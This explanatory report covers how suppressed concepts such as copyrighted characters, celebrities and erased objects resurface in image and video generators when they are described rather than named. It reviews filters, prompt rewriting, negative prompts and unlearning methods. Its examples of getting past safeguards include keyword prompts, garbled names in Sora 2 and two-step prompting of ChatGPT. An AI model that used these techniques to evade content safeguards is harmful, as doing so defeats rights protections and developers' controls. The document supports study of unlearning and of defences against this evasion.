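# Suppressed knowledge that resurfaces in AI models when it is described but not named

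## What it means to suppress a concept, and how to test whether it is gone

Developers of generative AI models often want to stop a model from producing something it learned in training (the target), such as a copyrighted cartoon character, a private person's details, or the text of a novel. Suppression is any measure that makes the model produce the target less often, whether or not it removes the stored knowledge. It usually works against direct prompts, which name the target, but often fails against indirect prompts, which describe the target or mention its usual surroundings without naming it.

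Nintendo's Mario is a harmless example of a suppressed concept. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 returned a content policy message when asked for Mario by name, but drew him when given descriptive keywords. For most of the models in the study, "videogame, plumber" was enough, and a person could type those words without having Mario in mind. Blocking the name clearly did not remove the ability to draw him. With other measures, it is much harder to tell whether a model has lost the concept itself or only the link between the concept and its name.

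### How a prompt becomes an image or a text

Most research on erasing visual concepts uses text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes their design. Developers add noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate an image, the model starts from random noise, estimates the noise, subtracts part of that estimate and repeats the process, typically for a few dozen steps.

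The prompt enters through a separate network, the text encoder, which turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called a vector. The encoder processes the words together, so its vector for "plumber" already depends on the "videogame" in front of it. The noise predictor takes in these vectors through cross-attention: at every step, each patch of the emerging picture computes a weight for each prompt vector and absorbs the weighted sum. A further device, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor *w* greater than 1:

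estimate = ε(empty) + *w* × [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

If a developer replaces the empty prompt with an unwanted concept, the same formula pushes each step away from that concept. This is called a negative prompt, and it is one way to suppress a concept without changing the model's weights.

Words other than "horse" can also activate a model's concept of a horse. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) points out that text encoders often behave like bags of words, registering which words occur with little regard to their order. A prompt with a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack can therefore produce much the same activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input) as a prompt that mentions a horse. Some newer generators can connect a description to its target in even more ways. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System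 Card* (2025), GPT‑4o's image generation is part of the chat model itself and can "use everything it knows", which presumably includes what it learned about plumbers and video games from text.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. It picks a token, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make real text more probable, which takes a lot of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It is part of what the International AI Safety Report (2026) calls post-training, the refinements developers make after pretraining.

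### Where suppression can act

The easiest place to intervene is outside the model. Early filters rejected prompts that contained a listed name or word. Current ones are more elaborate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that screens each request, followed by a monitor that checks the text and images going into the generator and the picture coming out. OpenAI tested one version of this system on prompts designed to provoke forbidden images. About 77% led to an acceptable picture, the filters blocked 22%, and 1.1% showed the user a forbidden image. However good such a filter is, it doesn't remove any knowledge from the generator. A filter that catches Spider-Man must also contain information about what Spider-Man looks like, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes, so the system may need that information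 even if its generator doesn't.

Refusal training changes a model's weights. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers, including polite refusals, more likely. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) present this as a way to make models resist misuse even when they have the relevant knowledge. The usual expectation is that nearly all of that knowledge survives, though how much does is an empirical question. O'Brien and colleagues cite a remark by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more training can revive the capabilities underneath.

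A developer can also edit the weights to try to remove the knowledge. Researchers call this unlearning, or concept erasure when the model is an image generator and the target is an object, a style or a person. The developer assembles a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should still handle well. The bluntest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set to make its text less probable. Other methods scramble the activations that forget-set inputs produce, or replace the true answer with a false one. In an image generator, the developer can retrain the noise predictor so that the target's name produces something neutral. How much of the knowledge remains afterwards is disputed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places most gradient-based methods on the lowest of its three levels of forgetting, where the model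 doesn't reveal the target under ordinary prompts but the weights may still hold it. At the middle level, the internal representation is weakened. The highest level, true forgetting, remains an open problem for large language models.

Finally, developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the target. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a list of suspicious terms and, in one version, a classifier that rechecked the flagged documents. A filtered model can't leak the missing material because it never stored it, though it can still use such material when a prompt supplies it. Filtering has to be done before an expensive training run, and the datasets are so large that nobody can be sure every relevant document was caught.

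### Removal and output suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals of unlearning that people often conflate, removal and output suppression. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data, and the reference method is to delete those data and train a new model from scratch. Output suppression makes certain content less likely to appear. Neither guarantees the other. A model may have a person's phone number in its weights even if it never outputs it. A model retrained without that number may still produce it by chance, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

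The problem is worse for concepts, because a concept isn't confined to a fixed set of files. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man, a model can still learn a good deal about him from photographs of children in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove far too much unrelated material.

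Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose a stricter definition in *Position*, reserving the term "machine unlearning" for cases with an exact forget set *F* inside the training data *D*. Because training involves chance, they compare distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds when the distribution of models it produces is within a stated distance of the distribution produced by retraining on *D* without *F*. They would call everything else by another name, such as suppression, editing or refusal. They consider the objections that many products only need the model not to disclose something, and that retraining a frontier model costs too much. They reply that preventing disclosure is a worthwhile goal but isn't unlearning, and that researchers who find retraining too expensive should name the substitute they compare against.

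Their definition suits a request to delete particular documents, but it suits concepts less well. In their own example, "forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels or other people's discussion of them. Most researchers still use "unlearning" loosely. The standard of comparison still applies to concepts, so a concept counts as removed when the model behaves as if it had never been trained on it.

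### Three explanations for a target's return

When an indirect prompt brings back a suppressed concept, the guard may simply have failed to detect the request. For example, a filter that searches for "Eiffel Tower" won't match a prompt about an iron lattice tower in France. We learn nothing new about the model from this failure, because the filter never changed the model.

Another possibility is retrieval, in which the suppression did change the model but cut only some of the paths to the stored knowledge, most likely those that start from the name. Words that often accompanied the target in training can then still lead the model to it, as "jockey" and "saddle" can lead to "horse".

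The last is reconstruction, in which the model works out the target from other knowledge or from the prompt, without any stored memory of it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) gives an example. After unlearning an algorithm that reverses a rearrangement of text common in data compression, a small language model rebuilt it from detailed hints 37.5% of the time, while the original model managed 0.8% with the same hints. Surviving memory can't explain that gap, because the original model remembered at least as much about the algorithm. However, the unlearning may also have changed how the model approaches problems.

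These explanations predict different results. If a filter was the only obstacle, switching it off makes the name work again. If the model retrieved the target, a model that never learned it should fail on the same prompt. If it reconstructed the target from the prompt, such a model should do about as well. A single picture can involve both retrieval and reconstruction. A prompt that lists a red cap, blue overalls and a bushy moustache describes much of Mario's appearance, but "videogame, plumber" describes almost none of it, so a recognisable Mario from those two words has to come largely from memory.

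### Comparing with a model that never learned the target

The natural baseline is therefore a model trained in the same way but without the target. Comparing the suppressed model with the model before suppression shows how much the suppression achieved, but not how much of the remaining recovery comes from what the model learned about the target in training. Excess recovery measures this. It is the rate at which the suppressed model produces the target minus the baseline's rate on the same prompts.

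Suppose a developer erases a cartoon lighthouse keeper, Old Fenwick, from an image generator, and trains a second generator on data that doesn't include him. Each generator draws 100 pictures for each kind of prompt, and judges count how many show Fenwick.

| Prompt (all figures invented) | Suppressed model | Never-trained model | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| His name | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
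| A full description of his face and clothes | 46% | 35% | 11 points |
| His usual setting only | 34% | 3% | 31 points |

The setting's 31 points of excess are much better evidence that knowledge of Fenwick remains in the model than the full description's 11, even though the description has the higher raw rate. Any competent generator would draw most of those pictures from such a full description, while the setting gives away very little. With 100 pictures behind each rate, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points for the description and 5 for the setting, so the 11 points could be luck and the 31 could hardly be. Excess recovery can also fall below zero, which isn't a sign of thorough removal. On questions with four options, a model ignorant of the subject gets about 25% right, so one that gets 5% right has some way of telling the correct answer from the others.

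The baseline also guards against tests that supply the answer themselves. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on questions about some fictional authors, and its score rose on questions about other fictional authors it had not been trained on. The questions shared patterns that had nothing to do with knowledge. They also examined an earlier test in which an optimised string of 100 tokens seemed to bring back unlearned answers. The string could hold roughly 1,500 bits, and the correct answers came to about 1,430, so the string itself might have supplied them.

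*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not treat a model never trained on the target as a perfect oracle, because the remaining data may carry information about the target and a different training recipe would give a different reference. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, which Bogen and colleagues trace to people's holiday photographs. Training a reference model is also expensive, so researchers mostly use small models or invented facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) does include a retrained reference for real material. With its Harry Potter component switched off, the model matched the retrained one on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions.

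Three areas of research measure suppression differently, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Jailbreak research, which studies prompts that get past safeguards, reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out forbidden output. This rate measures how well the safeguards hold, and researchers usually assume that the model has the knowledge behind them. Unlearning research reports scores on the forget and retain sets, sometimes after relearning, which is further training that brings the target back. Of four leading benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues review, only two include a retrained model for comparison. Probing research examines a model's activations instead of its answers, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the activations carry some piece of information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing these internal states, too, with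 a retrained model's, because output tests alone overstate forgetting. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) uses a baseline that is easier to obtain than a retrained model, namely questions the same model never knew. When eight models were told to answer wrongly, the probe still identified the right option with 70 to 87% accuracy, compared with 28 to 40% on the unknown questions. After unlearning, its accuracy fell to the unknown-question level, though Dingeto acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the lost knowledge back.

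## Copyrighted characters in commercial image and video generators

Midjourney, a company that sells subscriptions to an image generator, released version 6 of its model on 21 December 2023. Tom's Hardware reported that Reid Southen, a concept artist for Hollywood films, had posted images from it that almost exactly matched frames from *Dune*, *Black Widow* and other recent films. Many of his prompts named a film. Southen and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, then tested what the generator would draw when a prompt named neither a film nor a character.

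Midjourney often drew copyrighted characters that the prompt had not named. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, January 2024) shows recognisable pictures of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian from prompts that mentioned neither *Star Wars* nor its characters. The one-word prompt "screencap" produced pictures that closely resembled real film frames. Marcus and Southen found the same behaviour in OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which they used through Microsoft. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* lists some of their prompts: "animated sponge" gave SpongeBob SquarePants, "video game Italian" gave Mario, and "golden droid from a classic sci-fi movie" gave C-3PO.

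These prompts differ in how much they reveal about the character. The one for C-3PO states his colour, what he is and where he comes from. "Animated sponge" doesn't mention square trousers, a tie or buck teeth, so those details must have come from the model's training images. The sponge result is therefore good evidence of retrieval, but not of a failed safeguard, because there may not have been one.

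### Which services were suppressing anything

In January 2024, a journalist tested six services with some of the same prompts and some new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* reports that five of the services, including Midjourney, drew Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny and Darth Vader when asked for them by name. ChatGPT refused, saying it could not create images of copyrighted characters, but it then drew Mario for "video game plumber" and Sonic for "video game hedgehog".

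Microsoft's Bing Image Generator also ran on DALL·E 3 but did not block the characters' names, so comparing it with ChatGPT is close to testing the same model with and without a filter. The names worked only on Bing, while descriptions of the plumber and the hedgehog worked on both. The simplest reading is that the generator could produce all these characters and ChatGPT's filter mainly blocked their names. The comparison is rough because the two companies may have configured the model differently and the journalist did not count attempts.

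ChatGPT's guard did more than match names. Asked for "animated toys", ChatGPT drew only generic toys, however often the journalist tried, while Bing's toys included R2-D2. The Decoder also notes that Marcus and Southen ran their DALL·E 3 prompts in Microsoft Designer, and that the same prompts gave unobjectionable pictures in ChatGPT, which doesn't quite fit the Mario and Sonic results. Chance could explain the difference, and so could patches that OpenAI seems to have been making as complaints came in. Marcus and Southen describe a user whose prompt first produced C-3PO and later only a message that ChatGPT couldn't generate the image.

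Another user got ChatGPT to draw Mario in two steps. The user first asked for concept art of a plumber exploring mysterious pipes, and ChatGPT drew a mostly generic figure in a red cap. The user then asked for the character to look into the camera, and the new image showed Mario's face. A filter that checked each request separately would find nothing suspicious in either one.

Marcus and Southen use the term "existence proofs" for cases in which language models reproduced text almost word for word. The term also fits their own pictures, which show that indirect prompts can produce protected characters. The pictures don't show how often this happens, and readers see only the successful attempts.

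### Counting characters

He and colleagues, whose Mario example appeared in the previous section, measured how often keywords or a description produce a character without its name, which they call "indirect anchoring". They chose 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy. They ran most of the experiments on Playground v2.5, an image generator with public weights, and repeated some on three other open image generators and on VideoFusion, an open video model.

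They score each set of pictures in two ways. DETECT is the number of characters, out of 50, that a detector recognises in the pictures meant to show them:

DETECT = Σ *d*(*C*, image of *C*), where *d* is 1 if character *C* appears and 0 if not

The detector was GPT‑4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The researchers gave it each picture and asked whether the picture contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which. The other measure, CONS, catches generators that get a low DETECT by drawing something irrelevant. For each character, the researchers wrote down a general trait, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and a second model estimated the probability that the picture showed it. CONS is the average of these probabilities over all 50 characters. A good defence against copying lowers DETECT and leaves CONS unchanged, so someone who wanted a cartoon mouse still gets one.

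To find indirect prompts, the researchers asked GPT‑4 for descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name, and for 50 keywords per character. They then ranked the keywords in several ways. One ranking used the image generator's own text encoder. It turns the name and the keyword into vectors, *g*(name) and *g*(word), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = *g*(name) · *g*(word) / (‖*g*(name)‖ ‖*g*(word)‖)

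The researchers also ranked keywords without using the model, by counting the documents in which a keyword and the character's name occur together. They did this for three collections of ordinary text and for LAION‑2B, a large public collection of captioned web images. As a baseline, they had GPT‑4 pick the best keywords.

On Playground v2.5, prompts with the characters' names produced about 60% of the characters. The 60-word descriptions produced about 48% in one comparison and 42% in another. The five keywords with the highest LAION counts produced 39%, which is within run-to-run variation of the 42%. Twenty such keywords did better than a full description.

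So leaving out the name made surprisingly little difference. The result for five keywords is more informative, because five words give a model much less to build a likeness from. However, the request to GPT‑4 for these keywords allowed anything "very related" to the character as well as words for its appearance, and some such words could identify a character almost as directly as a nickname would.

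### Why words from the same captions work

A diffusion model learns from captioned pictures. If most captions containing certain words belong to pictures of one character, the model is likely to draw that character when a prompt contains those words, even if the prompt doesn't include the character's name.

Two ordinary words can together point to a character that neither would suggest alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "videogame" appears in 10,000 captions, 500 of them for pictures of Mario, and "plumber" appears in another large set of captions, 300 of them for pictures of Mario. Either word alone makes Mario an unlikely guess. But captions about other plumbers rarely mention video games, so suppose only 250 captions contain both words, and 240 of those are for pictures of Mario. Mario's share is then 96%.

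He and colleagues counted shared captions, which gives only the numerator of that fraction. "Red" probably shares many captions with Mario, but also with Spider-Man and Father Christmas. This is less of a problem because GPT‑4 had already limited the candidates to words connected with the character, and because a five-word prompt is much more specific than any one of its words.

Keywords chosen by LAION counts usually worked better than those chosen by counts from the text-only collections, which fits the explanation, since image generators learn from captions. Descriptions that the text encoder placed closer to the character's name also worked better. When the researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by this similarity, the most similar ones produced 24 of the 50 characters and the least similar ones 16. Caption counts and encoder similarity may partly measure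 the same thing, because encoders of this kind often learn from captioned pictures too. These findings are only correlations, because nobody retrained a generator with the word pairs removed from its captions to see whether the characters stopped appearing.

Misspelled names produced the characters much less often than keywords did. Playground v2.5 produced only 8 of the 50 characters when one letter of the name was replaced at random, and only one when three letters were replaced. Adding unrelated words such as "dancing" to a correctly spelled name made little difference. The generator apparently had no step for correcting a misspelled name, as a person does when reading "Maruo" next to "Nintendo". Its text encoder breaks an altered name into unfamiliar pieces that few training pictures linked to anything. With three letters changed, CONS also fell from about 0.74 to 0.33, which means the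 pictures usually didn't show even the general subject.

The name therefore seems to be one strong learned cue for the character, but it works only when spelled correctly, and ordinary words can also serve as cues. A developer's blocklist that catches every misspelling of "Mario" would mostly stop prompts that didn't work anyway, at least in this model, and would let "videogame, plumber" through.

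### Rewriting prompts and steering away from names

He and colleagues then tested two defences that do not change the model's weights. One is prompt rewriting, which DALL·E 3 already used. A language model expands the user's request into a longer prompt, with instructions not to name or describe copyrighted characters and to give the figure different features. The researchers imitated this step using GPT‑4 and a version of OpenAI's instructions that users had extracted from the system.

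The other defence is the negative prompt, which steers the picture away from whatever is written in it. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that the detector found in Playground v2.5's pictures over repeated runs.

| Prompt | No negative prompt | Character's name as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| Rewritten version of the name | 14.3 | 7.7 |
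| Description of about 60 words | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Five LAION keywords | 19.7 | 12.3 |

Rewriting alone halved the number of characters generated, to 14. Its effect was limited because a rewritten prompt could omit the character's name and still work well as an indirect prompt. The one for "Mario" describes a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. Across the set, rewritten prompts that failed to prevent the character contained more of its top five LAION keywords, an average of 0.67 against 0.39 for those that succeeded.

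Negative prompts did little on their own when the user's prompt was the name. The guidance formula from the previous section, with the negative prompt in place of the empty one, suggests a reason. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the difference between the two noise estimates is zero, and the formula reduces to

estimate = ε(Mario) + *w* × [ε(Mario) − ε(Mario)] = ε(Mario)

If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the model still draws Mario, but without the usual exaggeration. Rewriting the prompt as "a plumber in a video game" makes the two differ, so the picture can move away from Mario and towards the description.

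Combining prompt rewriting with a negative prompt made up of the character's name and ten top-ranked keywords worked well. Detections fell from 30.3 to 4.3, while CONS rose slightly from 0.75 to 0.81. In Stable Diffusion XL, detections fell from 33 to 1.7. The combination was less effective in VideoFusion, where they fell from 28.3 to 11.3. Using only "Copyrighted character" as a negative prompt had no effect, perhaps because image captions rarely mention a character's copyright status.

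The system can put "Mario" in the negative prompt only if it recognises that the user's prompt describes Mario, which He et al. assumed it would. In a separate test, a language model judged whether each of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts resembled a copyrighted character. It caught about 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary prompts. This result is encouraging for long descriptions, but a two-word prompt gives a detector much less to recognise, and many users who type one may not want the copyrighted character.

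### How far the counts can be trusted

Six of the researchers checked GPT‑4V's judgements on 200 pictures, and it agreed with their majority verdict 82.5% of the time. Errors at that rate make the exact counts doubtful. They can hardly explain a drop from 30 characters to 4, but the gap between 21.0 and 19.7 may not be meaningful. Agreement was lower, at 69%, when the question named the character to look for.

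A larger limit is that Playground v2.5 and the other open models had no suppression in place when He and colleagues compared names with descriptions. The 60% and 48% therefore measure how well two kinds of prompt work in unrestrained models. Only DALL·E 3 had a guard of its own, and the researchers show pictures of its response to 60-word descriptions but give no counts. They also give no baseline from a generator that had not been trained on the characters, so it is unknown how many of the 21 or so successful descriptions would have worked on such a model.

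### Symbols, celebrities and unsafe pictures

Yang and colleagues built a wider test, ImplicitBench, with more than 2,000 prompts that hint at a target without stating it. Just over 200 concern what they call general symbols, such as landmarks, logos, dishes and festivals, and about 300 concern celebrities in ten professions. Nearly all the rest are meant to elicit unsafe content. GPT‑4 wrote the descriptions of symbols and people. The researchers took the unsafe prompts from a public website where users of image generators had submitted them, then removed any that contained a word on a standard blocklist.

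Midjourney, DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion each generated four images per prompt. The researchers judged symbols with GPT‑4V and by eye. For celebrities, they used face recognition to compare each generated face with five real photographs of the person. They used two automatic classifiers to detect unsafe content.

The six models drew the right symbol between 82% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and 89% (DALL·E 3) of the time. Nobody was trying to suppress symbols like the Eiffel Tower, so this part of the test measures only how well models follow a hint. The hints are also generous; the one for the tower includes France, Paris and iron lattice. Success rates were lower for logos, from 36% to 61%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to how varied and abstract logos are. Logos may also be harder because they have to be exactly right, while any recognizable pizza counts as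 correct.

The celebrity prompts come closer to a test of suppression, because OpenAI had policies against depicting public figures. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produced matching faces more often than DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which tended to draw invented people who fitted part of the description. OpenAI's safeguards seem to have helped, although models can also differ for other reasons.

These prompts also distinguish retrieval from reconstruction better than most. The one for Michael Jackson includes his glove, his nickname, a dance and an album, but not the shape of his face. If face recognition software matches the generated face to his photographs, the model can hardly have worked that face out from the prompt. Success was more common for people with more search engine results, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that they appear more often in the training data. That agrees with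 the finding on captions and keywords, though search results are only a rough measure of how many training pictures show a person.

At least one of the two classifiers flagged 13% of the pictures DALL·E 2 made from the unsafe prompts, 18% of DALL·E 3's, 27% of Midjourney's and 30 to 33% of Stable Diffusion's. All the prompts had passed a word filter by design, so the figures show what such a filter misses. They are weaker evidence about suppressed concepts in this report's sense, because the prompts had no single agreed target and a classifier's label of "disturbing" is less clear-cut than a match with a particular face.

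### Sora 2 and the return of garbled names

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, in late September 2025. At first the company allowed videos of copyrighted characters unless the owner objected. Users made videos such as one of Pikachu shoplifting from a pharmacy, and OpenAI soon began requiring the owner's permission. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* describes tests of the safeguards that followed. Sora 2 refused prompts that named a Nintendo game, a television cartoon or a well-known live-streamer. When the prompts used a garbled name or a description instead, it recreated the game accurately and produced a clip that looked and sounded like the cartoon. The streamer's likeness was less exact, but the hair, glasses and voice were similar.

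Garbled names had mostly failed in Playground v2.5. Their success in Sora 2 suggests that some part of the system could interpret what the user meant when the filter could not. A language model that interprets prompts before passing them to the video model would have that effect, but 404 Media did not know how OpenAI's moderation worked, and a few successful prompts are not enough to confirm this explanation. Newer generators may well be better at inferring what people mean from what they type, which allows them to act on prompts that their filters fail to recognize.

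404 Media argues that OpenAI could stop such videos only by retraining the model without the material, and that Sora couldn't function without it. The tests don't establish this, because they are a handful of successes from the autumn of 2025, with no record of how many attempts failed. 404 Media itself says that longer lists of banned phrases and more checks on finished videos might get the problem under control. Checking the finished video has the advantage of not depending on how the user worded the request. The permission rule does seem to have given OpenAI little reason to remove anything, because a generator retrained without a character couldn't start drawing it as soon as the owner agreed.

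### Generic prompts in court

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for copyright infringement on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed on 4 September, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. The two suits were combined that November, Law360 reported. Warner Bros. alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", which names no character, led Midjourney to produce the studio's own superheroes. If the allegation is right, it also matters legally, because a company can argue that a user who types "Batman" chose to copy Batman, but that argument is weaker when the user asked only for superheroes.

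The allegation remains unproven. Midjourney's general defence is that copyright law's fair use exception permits training on images of protected characters, according to a Ukrainian news report, Syzov's *Midjourney* (2026). In July 2026 the company also asked the court to reject the claim of contributory infringement, which concerns its responsibility for what users do. Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports its argument that no evidence shows it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. In a further brief in August, Midjourney said that the studios relied on third parties' conduct and had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

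Midjourney relies here on *Cox v. Sony*, a March 2026 decision in which the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Their direct infringement claim, which concerns Midjourney's own conduct, doesn't depend on that dispute.

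The same studios have a similar case against MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss it. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that generating near-perfect likenesses of the characters was both direct and secondary infringement. The ruling means only that the claims may go forward.

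Midjourney's motion was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). On 29 September, a magistrate judge had approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' outside lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos, with captions, that it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. The experts could use the captions to count how often "superhero" appears beside Batman in Midjourney's own training data, whereas He and colleagues had to use public collections such as LAION.

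## A horse erased from Stable Diffusion

Unlike filters, rewritten prompts and negative prompts, concept erasure changes the generator's weights. Researchers often test it on everyday objects such as horses and churches, though few people want these removed. Software reliably recognises horses in pictures, so it is easy to count how many images still show one after erasure.

After a standard erasure of "horse" from Stable Diffusion, prompts containing the word mostly stop producing horses, but prompts about jockeys and racetracks often still produce them. More aggressive methods remove most of those horses too, and they also tend to ruin the model's images of donkeys and zebras. Researchers disagree about whether a better method could remove the horses without damaging the other animals.

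### Training against a name

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, needs no pictures of horses, only the word. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the picture probabilities they would like the edited model to have:

P_new(*x*) ∝ P_old(*x*) / P_old(horse | *x*)^η

Here P_old(horse | *x*) is the probability that the label "horse" fits picture *x*, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The formula divides the probability of an obvious horse picture by a number near 1, and the probability of a teapot picture by a much smaller number. When the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, horse pictures lose most of their share.

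A diffusion model works with noise estimates, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to turn this goal into a target for the estimate:

target = ε(empty) − η × [ε(horse) − ε(empty)]

In each training step, the model being edited partly generates a picture from the prompt "horse". A frozen copy of the original model then estimates the noise in this picture twice, once with the prompt and once without, which gives the two estimates on the right. ESD subtracts the difference between the "horse" estimate and the empty-prompt estimate, whereas ordinary guidance adds it. Training then moves the edited model's own estimate for "horse" towards the target. After 1,000 steps, the word "horse" steers the model away from horses.

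The training target applies only to the prompt "horse" and doesn't constrain "jockey" or "donkey", a weakness that *CRCE* (2025) also points out. The effect on those words depends on which weights the training changes. Gandikota and colleagues call cross-attention a "gateway to the prompt". When they trained only those layers to erase Van Gogh, his style disappeared if the prompt contained his name, and other painters' styles hardly changed. Training the remaining layers instead also removed Van Gogh-like features from pictures in other painters' styles. They therefore recommend training the cross-attention layers to erase named artists and the remaining layers to erase objects and nudity, where the erasure should also work on prompts that don't mention the erased concept.

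They tested the second version by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time, and using the prompt "an image of a" followed by the object's name. On average, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to erase, with 54.2% still recognised, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building. In a test on nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share erased from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects rose from 7% to 34%. These results showed as early as 2023 that more thorough erasure could do more damage to other concepts.

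### Editing what a word contributes

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) change the model without training it. Their method, UCE, edits the two matrices through which words enter cross-attention. One matrix turns a word's vector into a key, which determines which patches of the picture respond to the word. The other turns it into a value, which is the information those patches receive. UCE replaces each matrix so that the target word's vector produces the output that another word's vector used to produce.

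Let *c* be the vector of a word to erase, *c\** the vector of its replacement, and *p* the vector of a word to preserve. The new matrix *W* minimises

Σ ‖*Wc* − *W*_old *c\**‖² + Σ ‖*Wp* − *W*_old *p*‖²

where the first sum runs over the words to erase and the second over the words to preserve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one line:

*W* = (Σ *W*_old *c\*c*ᵀ + Σ *W*_old *pp*ᵀ) (Σ *cc*ᵀ + Σ *pp*ᵀ)⁻¹

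The edit takes less than a minute. With few words the last bracket may have no inverse, so the version that *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes includes a third term that guarantees one. A common choice is λ‖*W* − *W*_old‖², which penalises any change to the matrix. With that term, a single target and no list of words to preserve, the solution becomes much easier to read. For any word with vector *u*,

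*Wu* = *W*_old [*u* + *s*(*c\** − *c*)], where *s* = (*c* · *u*) / (λ + ‖*c*‖²)

For "horse", *s* is close to 1, so its output becomes that of the replacement. A word whose vector is perpendicular to that of "horse" has *s* = 0 and does not change. Other words change in proportion to their overlap with "horse". Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 0.2 for "jockey" and 0.6 for "donkey". The edit then leaves most of what "jockey" contributes, including whatever in it suggests a horse, and changes "donkey" three times as much. A larger edit would change "jockey" more, but would also harm "donkey" more.

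UCE is thus tied to the target's words even more directly than ESD is. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as a set of linear constraints on particular text embeddings, another name for these vectors. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests on the same ten kinds of object, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object to 2.6% on average, with no loss on the other nine. These results are excellent, but the tests named each object, which is the condition UCE is built for.

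### A jockey at a racetrack

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on prompts that left out the target's name. They erased five targets (horse, dog, cat, bear and castle) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They then searched captions in LAION, a public image collection, for words that tended to occur with each target's name. For horses these included "jockey", "saddle", "stable" and "polo", and for castles "moat", "turret" and "drawbridge".

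Each edited model then received direct prompts, as well as indirect ones built from these words. Two more sets of prompts tested for damage. Neighbour prompts name related concepts, such as a donkey when the target is a horse, and control prompts name unrelated ones, such as a cactus or a jellyfish. A classifier gave each picture one label from a list of 65. From these labels the researchers computed three main scores:

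- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is 1 minus the share of direct-prompt pictures that the classifier labels as the target.
- Indirect recovery rate (IRR) is the share of indirect-prompt pictures that it labels as the target.
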